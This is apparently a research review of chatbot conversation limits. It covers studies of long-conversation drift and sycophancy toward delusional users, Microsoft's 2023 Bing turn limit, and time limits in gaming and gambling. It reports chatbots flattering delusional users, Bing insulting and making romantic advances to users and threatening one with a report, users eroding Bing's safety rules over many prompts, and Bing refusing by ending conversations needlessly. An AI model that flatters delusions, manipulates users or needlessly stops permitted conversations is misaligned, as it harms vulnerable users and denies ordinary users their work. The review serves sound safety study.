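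The simulation probably exaggerates both effects. When two language models talk, each one's replies can make the other's more extreme, and the one playing the user had instructions to write like someone with these concerns. The classifier was trained on forum posts, so its score partly reflects the topic. Some of the forums were about depersonalisation, in which people feel unreal but usually know that this is only a feeling. A lower score therefore does not show that anyone's belief had weakened, because the chatbot may simply have changed the subject.

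### Models that become more careful

A longer conversation can also help a chatbot, because a pattern of worrying messages is easier to recognise than a single one. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) found that two versions of ChatGPT, GPT-4o and GPT-5, changed in opposite directions as conversations lengthened. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each with these models, half in the ordinary chat app and half through the developer interface. Another language model played a user with conspiracy theories, signs of mania or psychosis, or a pseudoscientific idea, and research assistants graded every reply.

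In the app, GPT-4o and GPT-5 referred the user to outside help about equally often overall. GPT-4o's referrals peaked at the fourth turn and then declined, whereas GPT-5's started low and rose until near the end. A ten-turn limit would have ended conversations with GPT-4o as its referrals were declining, but conversations with GPT-5 before it made most of its referrals.

GPT-5 was still far from safe, averaging almost one sycophantic remark per turn. Even a successful referral did not end the conversation. One simulated user kept chatting while reporting that they had called a crisis line, ridden in an ambulance and arrived at the hospital, and GPT-5 kept responding positively. The study is small, and the two human graders agreed only moderately on individual behaviours (a correlation of 0.41).

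Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, followed more models for slightly longer. They sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, from a fictional man, stressed, isolated and short of sleep, who gradually becomes psychotic. Four psychology students judged when each model began to treat the messages as a possible sign of illness.

Anthropic's three Claude 4.5 models recognized that the man might be ill between day 3 and day 6, and the two GPT-5.1 models did so on days 7 and 14. Six others, including GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro, took until days 21 to 26. The other four, DeepSeek-V3, Claude Sonnet 4 and the Pro and Flash versions of Gemini 2.5, never did. Even after recognizing this, GPT-5.1 never advised the man to step away from the chatbot, while the Claude 4.5 models did so on 23 to 28 of the 30 days. That advice works like a break reminder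 triggered by what the user writes rather than by a clock. It can also come too early, and the researchers thought Claude Haiku 4.5 treated the man as ill prematurely.

The messages become more alarming each day, so the test cannot separate the effect of length from that of content. Claude Opus 4.1 changed its approach abruptly on day 21, which looks more like a reaction to that day's message than to the accumulated messages. Sending the day-21 message in a new conversation would show whether the previous twenty had affected the response. If they had, a twenty-turn limit would have removed the accumulated messages just before several models reacted to them.

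In *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) tested five models with different amounts of conversation history. They used one simulated conversation with a user who believes that reality is a computer simulation, and scored the replies by hand. According to 404 Media, they tested the models at the first message, after 50 turns and after all 116. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro scored worse than GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Sterna and colleagues cite this work as showing that accumulated context makes models behave differently from one another.

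### How far newer models have fixed the problem

In August 2025, OpenAI admitted that its safeguards were less reliable in long conversations, two and a half years after Microsoft had said something similar about Bing. By October, OpenAI had results suggesting that it could reduce the problem. As Morrin describes, the company published a 40-turn test of how GPT-5 handles requests for suicide and self-harm instructions. The August version gave fewer desirable responses as the number of earlier messages rose, while the October version stayed more stable.

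Kirgis and colleagues saw an even larger change in GPT-5 at about the same time. The version available through the developer interface in mid-August showed roughly ten times as much negative behaviour as positive. When they repeated the test in early October, the ratio had reversed. The model's name had not changed, so outsiders had no obvious sign that the earlier result was out of date.

If models stay stable however long a conversation gets, a turn limit prevents little harm, though the interruption itself may still help the user. The results for GPT-5.4 suggest that OpenAI had not achieved this stability by March 2026. They do not contradict the October test, because 40 turns is much shorter than 175 and GPT-5.4 had to continue conversations that other models had already led into delusion. A model that stays stable in its own conversations might still do badly when it takes over a delusional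 one, as happens when a company replaces the model behind an existing chat.

Comparisons between companies are difficult. In December 2025, Anthropic published results from conversations that apparently ran to 15 turns, but it gave only overall rates, which cannot show whether the replies got better or worse as the conversations went on. Results can also depend on the interface used for testing. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behaviour through the developer interface as in the app. *DelusionEval* tested models through developer interfaces, so its rates may not match what people see in an app.

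### Whether clearing the context restores good behaviour

Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, tested whether undoing a user's pressure on a model requires removing the earlier conversation, as a turn limit does, or whether telling the model to forget it is enough. In the test, a user insists with increasing force on a wrong answer to a factual question, such as whether toads are frogs. The model then answers again after one of several attempts to undo the pressure.

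Shnaidman tested seven small models that anyone can download on two sets of 500 questions, giving 14 combinations of model and question set. A combination counted as recovered if its average results returned almost exactly to their level without any pressure.

| Attempt to undo the pressure | Combinations that recovered, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| The user asks the model to ignore the earlier pressure | 2 |
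| The user admits to having been wrong | 2 |
| A higher-priority instruction warns the model about the pressure | 2 |
| The model checks its own answer | 3 |
| A neutral summary replaces the conversation | 11 |
| A restatement of the task replaces the conversation | 12 |
| The earlier conversation is gone | 14 |

The perfect score in the last row is unsurprising, because deletion leaves the model with almost the same text as in the comparison without pressure. In the top rows, where the wrong claim stayed in the context, even an explicit retraction rarely restored the original behaviour. A break reminder or a night's pause also leaves the context unchanged, so neither would be likely to stop drift if the user resumes the conversation.

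In five badly affected combinations, the full conversation history made the wrong answer 46 percentage points more likely than without pressure. Deleting the most forceful message reduced this increase to 41 points, and deleting the next most forceful as well reduced it to 28. The effect disappeared only when every message pressing for the wrong answer was deleted.

Neutral conversations of similar length left the probability of the wrong answer practically unchanged. *DelusionEval* does not contradict this, because its added messages came from the same troubled conversations and it had no comparison with added neutral messages. The harm seems to come from the content of the conversation, and the number of turns matters because it lets more harmful content accumulate. A turn limit would therefore interrupt a long, harmless conversation about tax returns as readily as a delusional spiral.

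The automatic summaries in today's chat apps might not work as well as the neutral summaries did. Shnaidman's summary included an instruction not to treat the user's claims as verified evidence. An automatic summary might preserve a delusion as well as the original messages did if, for instance, it recorded that the user had "discovered" a code and not that the user believed there was one.

Adding trusted evidence can also counteract a bad history without deleting it. When Shnaidman did this and kept the whole conversation, accuracy rose from 37% to 93%. But the evidence came from the test's answer key, and a chatbot has no comparable source for checking whether a user's neighbours are spying on them.

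All of this evidence comes from small models answering multiple-choice questions, where the false belief exists only in the context, whereas in a delusional spiral the user believes it too. A reset gives that user a chatbot that has not yet agreed with them, but they can restate the whole theory in their first message, as the participant with the ritual message did deliberately. The benefit of the reset then depends on how the model responds to the theory at the start of a conversation, and on whether persistent memory has carried over some of the old one.

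### The case for judging whole conversations

Many safety tests are too short to detect harm that builds over a long conversation. Morrin notes that tests with several turns tend to use five, while harmful spirals often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. Many tests also grade only the last reply, which Morrin compares to aiming alcohol programmes only at people who already have jaundice.

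Morrin proposes evaluating the whole conversation instead. Researchers would record when a chatbot first validates a doubtful belief, whether it later corrects itself, and how long it keeps giving safety advice. They would also compare short tests with much longer conversations, to see whether a good result over five turns predicts how the chatbot behaves at the two-hundredth. This matters because a single score per conversation made GPT-4o and GPT-5 look alike, even though their referrals followed opposite trends.

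Morrin suggests estimating how many turns usually pass before the first sign of risk, which would help in choosing a turn limit. A limit of 100 turns could prevent much of the trouble if it typically began around turn 150. If it began at turn three, any limit that people would tolerate would come too late to prevent it, but might still stop it from building up. Morrin cites research in which behaviours such as empathy and talk of a relationship usually appeared after the second turn and then snowballed. These behaviours are not harmful in themselves, but they suggest that a harmful process can start very early.

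Longer tests would still not measure the user's state of mind. Morrin points out that two people can write nearly the same thing in very different states of mind, and that the patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say the least. Morrin therefore wants researchers to ask people after a conversation how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against their belief, and how strongly they want to continue. Morrin also wants researchers to find out afterward how those people slept.

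### Whether more use makes people worse off

No study has yet settled whether chatbots cause psychosis, so *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) uses the term "AI-associated psychosis". Studies of ordinary users mostly measure loneliness and social life, which are easier to study than psychosis but are only indirectly related to it.

In a four-week trial of 981 participants that MIT and OpenAI published in 2025, there was a small link between longer daily chatbot use and loneliness. The trial does not show which caused the other, because participants chose how long to chat.

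*Living with AI Companions* (2026) covers a longer period. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower well-being. The follow-up makes the study more informative than a single survey, but the researchers didn't assign people to keep or give up their companions, so those whose social lives were already shrinking might well have kept the chatbot for that reason. Nearly two-thirds of the participants also dropped out, although the researchers adjusted for this statistically.

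Random assignment avoids the bias that can arise when people choose whether to use a chatbot. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* assigned people either to chat with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or to play a game without AI for three weeks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes what appears to be the same trial, with 183 participants and word games for the comparison group. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships with other people. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot. These results count against the idea that regular companion use harms most people, but three weeks of assigned chats is much less exposure than months of heavy voluntary use.

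A November 2026 trial comes closer to testing a daily limit, because participants had to stop using chatbots. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

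The two-week group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations. Two weeks after the trial ended, the difference was 0.16. The two-week group also saw people in person more often and felt better supported, but the groups did not differ significantly in mood or general well-being. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%). The researchers allowed for this in their analysis, but the uneven dropout could still have influenced effects this small.

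These participants were not the people conversation limits are mainly meant to protect. About 84% used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. They had also agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, which someone deeply attached to a chatbot might refuse.

The trial also does not show that using chatbots less would have the same effect as stopping. Participants who had spent more time per day with AI did not benefit more from stopping, although those who had held their accounts for longer did. Zhao and colleagues suggest that part of the benefit came from participants asking other people for things, such as recipes or ideas for work, that they would otherwise have asked a chatbot for. A two-hour daily limit would rarely lead people to do this, because asking a chatbot for a recipe takes about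 a minute.

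## Microsoft's turn limit on Bing Chat in 2023

In February 2023, Microsoft cut conversations with its new Bing chatbot to five turns, because some long conversations had produced hostile or romantic replies. Over the next four months it raised the limit to 30, which few users reached. Microsoft meant the limit to keep the chatbot from drifting in long conversations, but it made several other changes in the same weeks, and nobody studied the effect on users.

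### The first ten days

The new Bing opened on 7 February to testers from a waiting list. According to *The new Bing* (2023), Microsoft's description of the product and its safety measures, it paired the search engine with a chatbot that ran on GPT-4, a model OpenAI had not yet released to the public. Within days, testers were publishing conversations in which the chatbot insulted them.

*Bing* (Willison, 2023) collects several conversations with the chatbot. In one, a user asked where the second *Avatar* film was showing. The film had been out for two months, but Bing replied that it was not yet released, and then that the year was 2022. In the messages Willison quotes, the mistake about the film appears on the second turn. Bing complained that the user was wasting its time no earlier than the eighth turn, and by the end it was asking for an apology. A five-turn limit would have prevented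 the hostility but not the error that started the argument.

In the most famous conversation, which lasted two hours, *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose asked the chatbot about its "shadow self", the part of a personality that a person represses. According to Pringle's *Microsoft's ChatGPT-powered Bing is becoming a pushy pick-up artist* (2023), the chatbot wrote that its real name was Sydney, that it loved Roose and that he did not love his wife. Roose tried to change the subject by asking for help buying a rake. The chatbot gave sensible advice, then resumed its declarations of love, according to WHYY's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some 'crazy and unhinged things'* (2023). One would expect this if the earlier messages were still shaping the replies.

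Bing sometimes gave bad replies without a long conversation. Marvin von Hagen, a student who had published Bing's hidden instructions, asked what it knew about him and what it thought of him. Bing searched the web, found his posts about the instructions, and replied that he was a potential threat whom it might report to the authorities. Search results prompted this reply, so no turn limit could have prevented it.

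### The limit of 17 February

On 15 February, Microsoft reported in *The new Bing & Edge* that in conversations of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies outside its designed tone. Microsoft gave two likely causes: a very long conversation could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes copied the tone of the user's messages. The company added that the tone problem took a lot of prompting, so most people would not see it.

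Clearing the context should help with both, but only briefly with the second. A user who is still angry, or still asking about the chatbot's secret desires, will set the same tone in the next conversation.

Two days later, Microsoft announced the limit in another post titled *The new Bing & Edge*. Users could take 5 turns per conversation, which Microsoft called a session, and 50 turns per day. After the fifth turn, Bing prompted the user to start a new topic. Clicking a broom icon cleared the context and let the user continue.

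Microsoft justified the limit with usage data. It reported that the vast majority of testers found their answer within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. According to a spokesperson cited in *Microsoft Is Now Limiting Bing Chat Questions* (Comeau, 2023), 90% of conversations had fewer than 15 messages and less than 1% had 55 or more.

The 1% figure understates how intrusive the limit was. If Microsoft counted the messages on both sides, 15 messages is about seven and a half turns, so at least one conversation in ten was too long for a five-turn limit, as were any that ended on the sixth or seventh turn. The trouble Microsoft had described began at 15 questions, or about 30 messages, which far fewer conversations reached. Microsoft did not explain in its announcement why it chose five turns over ten or twelve. The low number left a wide margin of safety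 but interrupted many conversations that were nowhere near 15 questions long.

### What the reset changed

With each message, Bing's software sent the model the recent conversation, the top search results and Microsoft's standing instructions. Clicking the broom icon removed the conversation, so an earlier declaration of love could no longer affect the next reply. To the extent that the limit worked, it did so by preventing more than a few turns of bad material from building up in the conversation.

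Willison suggested that the strange replies might instead have occurred because Microsoft's instructions dropped out of the context in long conversations. A reset would have fixed that too. But the system Microsoft described in April sent the instructions with every message, so his explanation works only if the design changed between February and April.

The limit did much less to reduce the time people spent chatting. Users could start a new conversation at once, and at two minutes a turn, 50 turns a day still allowed an hour and forty minutes of chat, split across ten conversations. The daily limit capped total use, but at the same pace, the 300 turns that Microsoft allowed from June would take ten hours. The daily limit may not have been meant to protect users from long hours. When Microsoft raised the limit per conversation but not the daily one, gHacks' *Microsoft pumps Bing Chat sessions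 to 8 turns* suggested that overloaded servers might be part of the reason.

### From five turns to thirty

The original limit lasted four days. On 21 February, Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge* announced an increase to 6 turns per conversation and 60 per day, after many testers asked for longer chats. The company attributed the limit to "a handful of cases" involving long conversations, which it wrote that internal testing would not typically turn up. Microsoft may have had some warning, however. Mollman (2023), in *'You are irrelevant and doomed'*, describes a complaint that a user in India posted on Microsoft's support forum in November 2022, quoting similarly hostile replies from an earlier chatbot called Sydney. *Fortune*, which published Mollman's article, could not confirm that the replies were authentic.

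Microsoft soon raised the limits further. Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023) dates most of the March increases. Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* (2023) covers the rise to 100 turns a day, and Okemwa's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023) covers the last increase. OnMSFT (2023) reported the rise to 120 turns a day and said that Microsoft had briefly returned the limit per conversation to six by mistake.

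| Date in 2023 | Turns per conversation | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 |
| Early March | 8 | 100 |
| 7 March | 8 | 120 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| 14 March | 15 | 150 |
| 25 March | 20 | 200 |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 |

By mid-March, users could again have conversations as long as those in which Microsoft had reported trouble a month earlier. The whole *Avatar* argument, as Willison quotes it, would have fitted within the limit.

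In September 2023, some users asked for 40 or 50 turns so that they could work on research papers. Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive in charge of Bing, answered that "nobody hits 30", according to OnMSFT. That can't have been literally true, given the requests. He described the limit as mainly a way to slow down bots and remind people to start a new conversation when they changed the subject. Its original purpose had apparently become less important, although a February 2024 document still listed it as a measure against "conversational drift" (Microsoft, 2024).

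By then Microsoft had renamed the chatbot Copilot and was dropping the limits for some users. It lifted the daily limit for free users in January 2024, according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft lifts free Copilot daily limit* (2024). In April, Microsoft (2024) removed both limits for paying business customers and advertised "unlimited conversations" as a benefit. Microsoft's *Features in Copilot* still listed 30 turns per conversation for people without that subscription. Selling long conversations as a premium feature suggests that the company no longer regarded them as a serious hazard.

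Two years after the launch, Microsoft's *Announcing Free, Unlimited Access to Think Deeper and Voice* invited everyone to have "an extended conversation" with what it called "your ultimate AI companion".

### How users reacted

The complaints came mostly from people with long tasks. In a post on Microsoft's forum, *Please consider increasing the number of interactions with Bing Chat*, DaleRoss (2023) wrote that he had used Bing to draft a programming course and a video script, and that the five-turn limit made both impossible. Answering Bing's clarifying questions used up the turns. He tried to get round the limit by starting a new conversation and asking Bing to continue the previous one. Bing agreed, but mistakenly suggested that it had been helping him make a chocolate cake.

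His failed attempt is decent evidence that the reset cleared the context and that Bing had no persistent memory. It also shows what he lost in the reset, and other kinds of conversation limit cause the same loss. A determined user could still have copied the important parts of an old conversation into a new one by hand.

Other users missed the chatbot's personality. In replies to DaleRoss, one user recalled that Sydney had been "way more cheerful" at first, and another blamed the limit on people who had abused the chatbot for hours. Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness* reports that many testers thought the chatbot's eccentricities made it interesting.

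Popular Science also pointed out a benefit that Microsoft had not mentioned. Some users had steered the chatbot past its safety rules through a long series of prompts, which is much harder in five turns. But both Popular Science and Willison expected people to find new ways past the rules before long.

### Did the strange replies become rarer?

The limits probably reduced Bing Chat's strange replies, but the evidence is thin. Willison wrote that Microsoft had reined Sydney in, but he was judging the new rules on 17 February, the day they appeared. Parakhin promised "significant" improvements a week later, and other Microsoft executives cited better quality when they raised the limit. None of them gave a rate of strange replies before and after the limits were introduced.

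Microsoft could measure something close to this by having one model play a user in simulated conversations with Bing, then having GPT-4 label the results for harmful content. GPT-4 followed guidelines that Microsoft had checked against human labels. Microsoft repeated the measurements whenever it changed a safeguard. Its April document describes the method but does not report what Microsoft found about the turn limit.

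Published cases are a poor guide to how often Bing Chat conversations went badly. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, told NPR that there had been a handful of bad examples among a million testers, but that count includes only conversations Microsoft knew about. Microsoft's *The New Bing and Edge*, a post from March, reports about 45 million chats in the first month, with roughly three per session. If "chats" means turns, as it does in the company's posts about the limit, there were around 15 million conversations. If 1% of them had reached 50 messages, the same share as before the limit, there would have been 150,000 long conversations. Most of these may have gone well, or people may not have posted the ones that went badly.

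Even a clear fall in strange replies would be hard to attribute to the turn limit, because Bing also stopped discussing itself on the same day. The Star's *Microsoft Bing AI ends chat when prompted about 'feelings'* (2023) describes a reporter who clicked on Bing's suggested question about how it felt to be a search engine. Bing replied that it preferred not to continue the conversation. The best-known strange replies were about the chatbot's feelings, name and rules, so this change alone could have eliminated many of them in conversations of any length.

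Bing refused too often. In late April, Parakhin announced a more than threefold reduction in the worst category of cases where Bing ended a conversation for no obvious reason, according to Search Engine Roundtable (2023).

In late February, Microsoft also added tags that marked which parts of the model's context came from the user, from search results and from Bing itself. gHacks' *Bing Chat AI's new tagging system improves interactions significantly* (2023) explains that the model had sometimes confused the user's words with its own. Comeau may have run into this when Bing listed switching to an iPhone 14 among the things it had learned about him, although he had never mentioned a phone. If such mix-ups caused much of the trouble, the tags addressed the cause, whereas the turn limit had only kept conversations too short for the confusion to build up.

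Parakhin said Microsoft needed the tags before it could introduce a new set of instructions, and needed the new instructions before it could raise the turn limit. Microsoft also adjusted behaviour that made replies seem "defensive or adversarial", and let users choose between precise, balanced and creative answers. Its engineers were changing the product daily.

Microsoft raised the limit past 15 turns, to 20 and then 30, which it is unlikely to have done if the strange replies of February had returned in force. This suggests that length alone didn't cause them and that Microsoft's other changes produced most of the lasting improvement. The limit seems to have been useful mainly as a stopgap while engineers made those changes. But this is an inference from the company's decisions, and the public may also have lost interest in provoking the chatbot once the novelty wore off.

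Microsoft could have run a better test by randomly assigning testers to a limit of five or fifteen turns and comparing the replies. It tested the 20-turn limit before confirming it, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit* (2023), but released no such comparison.

### What nobody measured

A comparison of replies would still not have shown whether the limit protected anyone. Microsoft measured harmful content, claims not supported by the sources, and attempts to bypass the rules, all of which are properties of the text. The evidence of effects on people is anecdotal. Roose said on a podcast that he could not sleep that night, and Matt O'Brien, an Associated Press reporter whom the chatbot had compared to Hitler, said he was deeply unsettled. Both were journalists testing a new product and knew that it had no feelings. Nobody tracked how other users slept,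 what they came to believe or whether they felt worse.

No one tracked where people went when they reached the limit. ChatGPT had been available since November 2022, and DaleRoss mentioned having conversations there of more than a dozen turns. If others did the same, the limit moved some long conversations to another company's chatbot, which could have been better or worse for the users.

The timing also makes Bing a weak guide to the harms that later prompted calls for limits. Microsoft introduced the five-turn limit when the new Bing was ten days old, too soon for anyone to have spent months in a delusional spiral with it, and most people were using it to look things up.

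## Time limits and pauses in video games, gambling and phone apps

Limits on games and gambling can reduce use, but the people who get round them are often the heaviest users. South Korea's night-time gaming ban barely changed how long teenagers spent online or slept. China's much stricter limits probably cut minors' screen time, but without measurable gains in sleep, health or grades. Forced pauses keep online gamblers away for longer than the pause itself, while spending limits lead some to switch to other operators. Researchers have studied these limits more closely than Bing's turn limit, but many also had data from only one company.

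### South Korea's night-time ban

From November 2011, South Korea required online game companies to lock out players under 16 between midnight and 6 a.m. One purpose was to get children to sleep more (Bahk, 2021, *Korea to lift game curfew for children*).

*Effect of the Online Game Shutdown Policy on Internet Use* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2018) used a national survey of about 244,000 students between 2011 and 2015 to compare students aged 15 or below, whom the policy covered, with older students. In 2012, daily internet use fell by 3.6 minutes more in the younger group. The difference was 3.2 minutes in 2013, and by 2014 it was no longer statistically significant. The policy had no detectable effect on sleep or internet addiction.

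Lee, Kim and Hong, in *Ex-post evaluation of illegalizing juvenile online game after midnight*, used a different method to analyse the 2011 and 2012 rounds of what appears to be the same survey. They found that the ban raised the chance of being a heavy internet user by 1.6 percentage points and added 1.5 minutes of sleep. The two analyses found opposite effects on internet use, which is unsurprising if the true effect was close to zero.

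Neither analysis measured gaming after midnight. Teenagers may have stopped playing at night and gone online at other times, or few under-16s may have been playing that late before the ban. However, *A Study on the effect of the policy of online game shutdown* looked at gaming time itself and found no effect from the ban or from a parallel scheme that relied on parents.

A tiny average effect can include a large benefit for a few people. If one student in forty had been losing an hour of sleep to late-night games, and the ban restored all of it, average sleep would rise by 1.5 minutes, which is the increase Lee, Kim and Hong found. Their result doesn't show that this happened, but a survey average can't rule it out. The same problem would affect any evaluation of chatbot limits that averaged over all users, because most users are not at risk.

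The government decided in 2021 to abolish the ban. According to Bahk, ministries concluded that it had no positive effect and did not reflect changes in how people played. The repeal took effect on 1 January 2022 and left a system in which parents choose the permitted hours, according to ungovr's *South Korea*.

### China's limits for minors

In November 2019, China began requiring game companies to limit under-18s to 90 minutes of play a day, or three hours on public holidays, and to block them from playing between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. Since September 2021, minors have been allowed to play online games only from 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays. Players register with an official identity document, and the game logs minors out when their time is up.

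The largest study of these rules found no reduction in heavy gaming. Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment*, obtained records from Unity, a company whose software many developers use to build games. The records covered 7 billion hours of play in China, from 11 weeks before the 2019 limit took effect to 11 weeks after. The researchers counted a week as heavy if someone played more than four hours a day on six days. At reviewers' request, they later repeated the analysis for the 2021 limit.

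| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 limit: profiles playing heavily in a given week | 0.77% | 0.88% |
| 2019 limit: average hours per week | 1.64 | 1.76 |
| 2021 limit: profiles playing heavily in a given week | 0.44% | 0.59% |
| 2021 limit: average hours per week | 1.29 | 1.51 |

These increases do not mean that the limits backfired. Over the same weeks of 2019, heavy play rose more in Belgium, Poland and Sweden, which had not introduced limits, than in China. The researchers had also decided in advance to treat only a doubling of the odds as meaningful, and the 2019 increase was 14%. They then followed 10,000 profiles that had been active every week and again found no fall in heavy play.

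The main objection is that Unity's records contain no ages, so the researchers could not separate minors from adults, whom the limits did not affect. Zendle and colleagues cite a report by Tencent, China's largest game company, that minors accounted for 6.4% of playing time on its games in September 2020. If minors made up the same share of heavy players in the Unity data and all of them had stopped, the proportion of heavy profiles would have fallen from 0.77% to about 0.72%. Ordinary variation was far larger. When the researchers compared single weeks before and after the change, the odds of heavy play ranged from 39% lower to 68% higher.

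Even a completely successful limit could therefore have gone unnoticed. Zendle and colleagues acknowledge that the missing ages are a key limitation, but still think the most plausible explanation is that the policy was ineffective. Their data do not really support a conclusion either way about minors.

Another difficulty is that Unity's customers are mostly small developers, while the companies that reported enforcing the limits were very large ones such as Tencent. Some minors may have left Tencent's games for smaller ones that did not check ages, and the study would then have measured play in the games they moved to. But there was no surge of new players, as installations fell from about 127 million a week to 119 million.

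Comparing minors with adults gives a different result. Wang's *Restricting Video Games in China* used a national household survey to compare high-school students under 18 with those aged 18 and 19, before and after the 2021 limit. The minors' daily internet use fell by 56 minutes relative to the older students, or 21% of the earlier average. The share who played games at all fell by 10 to 11 percentage points, from 58%.

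The fall in internet use is larger than the lost gaming time can explain, so something else must have contributed. Wang calculates that a typical student who had kept to the 2019 limit and then obeyed the 2021 one would have cut gaming from 1.23 hours a day to 0.43, or by 48 minutes. The survey rounds took place in 2020 and 2022, when the pandemic was disrupting school life, and each included fewer than a thousand people of high-school age. Students also estimated their own internet use. The evidence that the 2021 limit reduced internet use is fairly convincing, but the size of the reduction is uncertain.

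Minors did not clearly benefit from the time they gained. Wang found no significant improvement in study time, exercise, health or class rank, and sleep fell by about three minutes a night. Exam results for 19,203 students in the city of Binzhou also showed no robust effect, although scores dipped slightly in some groups of students who had turned 18 and could play freely again. As in South Korea, these results are averages, and about two-fifths of the students had not been playing games in the first place.

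### Borrowed accounts and other screens

Chinese minors can get round the limits by borrowing an adult's identity. Zhou, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Compliance and alternative behaviors of heavy gamers in adolescents*, surveyed 430 young people who had played for at least two hours a day before the 2021 limit. Three months after the limit began, 14% said they used a family member's identity to play and 3% said they rented an account. Wang cites reports from parents and students that about a third of minors use their parents' accounts. Zhou and colleagues recruited through teachers, so some children may have been reluctant to admit breaking the rules.

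The children who broke the rules had been playing for an average of 265 minutes a day before the limit, compared with 211 for the whole group. If heavy play causes harm, the limit was least effective for the children most at risk.

Facial recognition helps only if adults cooperate. *Effect of online game policy on smartphone game play time*, a survey of 459 rural teenagers by Yang and colleagues (2023), describes children who trick relatives into passing the face check and grandparents who hand over their phones. Gaming still fell over the following year, from 3.5 to 2.6 hours a week among teenagers the researchers classed as addicted. But the survey had no comparison group, and people selected for high addiction scores tend to score lower the next time anyway.

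When a game was locked, 59% of the heavy gamers in Zhou's survey watched short videos and 51% watched anime or television series. Many also did things the government would have liked: 38% went out with family or friends, 36% played sports and 32% slept. Respondents could choose several answers, and their answers don't show whether they did any of these things more than before. A teenager who already watched videos every evening would count as substituting videos for games in Zhou's survey but would show no change in Wang's study, which may be why Wang found no clear rise in short-video use.

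School holidays may affect students' internet use as much as gaming restrictions do. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Potential effects of a gaming restriction policy*, followed 546 Chinese students from a summer holiday through the school term to the winter holiday. Internet use fell during term and partly rebounded in the winter holiday. They suggest that stable routines and meaningful activities may work better than restricting gaming alone.

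### Forced pauses in online gambling

Online gambling provides better evidence on pauses, because one operator tested them in a randomised trial. Norsk Tipping, Norway's national gambling company, interrupts anyone who has gambled online for about an hour without stopping. A countdown appears, normally for 90 seconds, and the player can't bet until it ends. For about a month in spring 2020, the company kept most players on the normal pause and randomly assigned the others to pauses of 90 seconds, 5 minutes or 15 minutes, with an added logout button.

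Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues (2023), in *Cooling Off and the Effects of Mandatory Breaks in Online Gambling*, analysed the 12,510 players who had at least one pause before the trial and one during it. Players who usually resumed quickly responded most to the longer pauses, although the researchers had expected them to be the most impatient. The time before these players gambled again rose by 368% with the 5-minute pause and by 1,863% with the 15-minute pause, compared with 241% and 966% for players who usually resumed more slowly. The first group's percentages are so large partly because their usual gap was very short.

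Part of the increase is the forced pause itself, but many players also stayed away voluntarily after it ended. *The Effect of Mandatory Play Breaks on Subsequent Gambling Behavior*, an earlier analysis of the same trial, found that 15-minute pauses led to disproportionately longer voluntary pauses and that players did not bet more when they came back.

Some earlier research had suggested that they might. *The Effect of a Mandatory Play Break on Subsequent Gambling Behavior* (Auer and Griffiths, 2022), a study of 7,190 people using Norsk Tipping's gambling terminals, found higher spending in the 24 hours after a forced 90-second stop than after a voluntary stop just before the hour was up. But the people who stopped voluntarily may have been less intense gamblers. Random assignment removes this bias, so the trial is the better guide to long pauses. It cannot show whether a 90-second pause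 is better than none, because every group had a pause of at least 90 seconds.

The effect mostly faded when the normal pause returned. Only players who had sat through more than nine 15-minute pauses still waited noticeably longer (60% to 66%) before gambling again.

About 97% of players in every group were still gambling with Norsk Tipping after the trial, so the longer pauses did not drive customers away permanently. But Hopfgartner and colleagues had no data from other operators, so they could not tell whether players spent the 15-minute pause gambling at another online casino.

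### Spending limits and other operators

Sweden's experience suggests that many gamblers would choose another casino if one limited them. In July 2020, the government capped online casino deposits at 5,000 kronor a week, then about $560. The cap applied separately to each operator, so a customer of five operators could still deposit 25,000 kronor a week.

*Effects of a National Preventive Intervention Against Potential COVID-19–Related Gambling Problems* (Håkansson, Sundvall and Lyckberg, 2022) reports a survey of 619 people who had reached the cap at Svenska Spel, the state-owned operator. Among the 372 who knew about the cap, 39% said they gambled less overall as a result, 47% about the same and 8% more. After reaching the cap, 83% used more than one operator for casino games, poker or bingo, though many may already have had several accounts.

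People with gambling problems were more likely to move, as the answers of the 327 respondents with a usable risk score show.

| Answer | Moderate-risk or problem gamblers | Other gamblers |
|---|---|---|
| More online casino play at other operators | 42% | 19% |
| More gambling overall | 11% | 2% |
| Less gambling overall | 39% | 37% |
| Cap was a good idea | 56% | 42% |

So the people most likely to approve of the cap were also the most likely to get round it. That makes sense if they wanted help to stop and could not do it alone. Even in this group, far more people reported gambling less than gambling more. However, the operator ran the survey itself, and nobody checked customers' answers against records.

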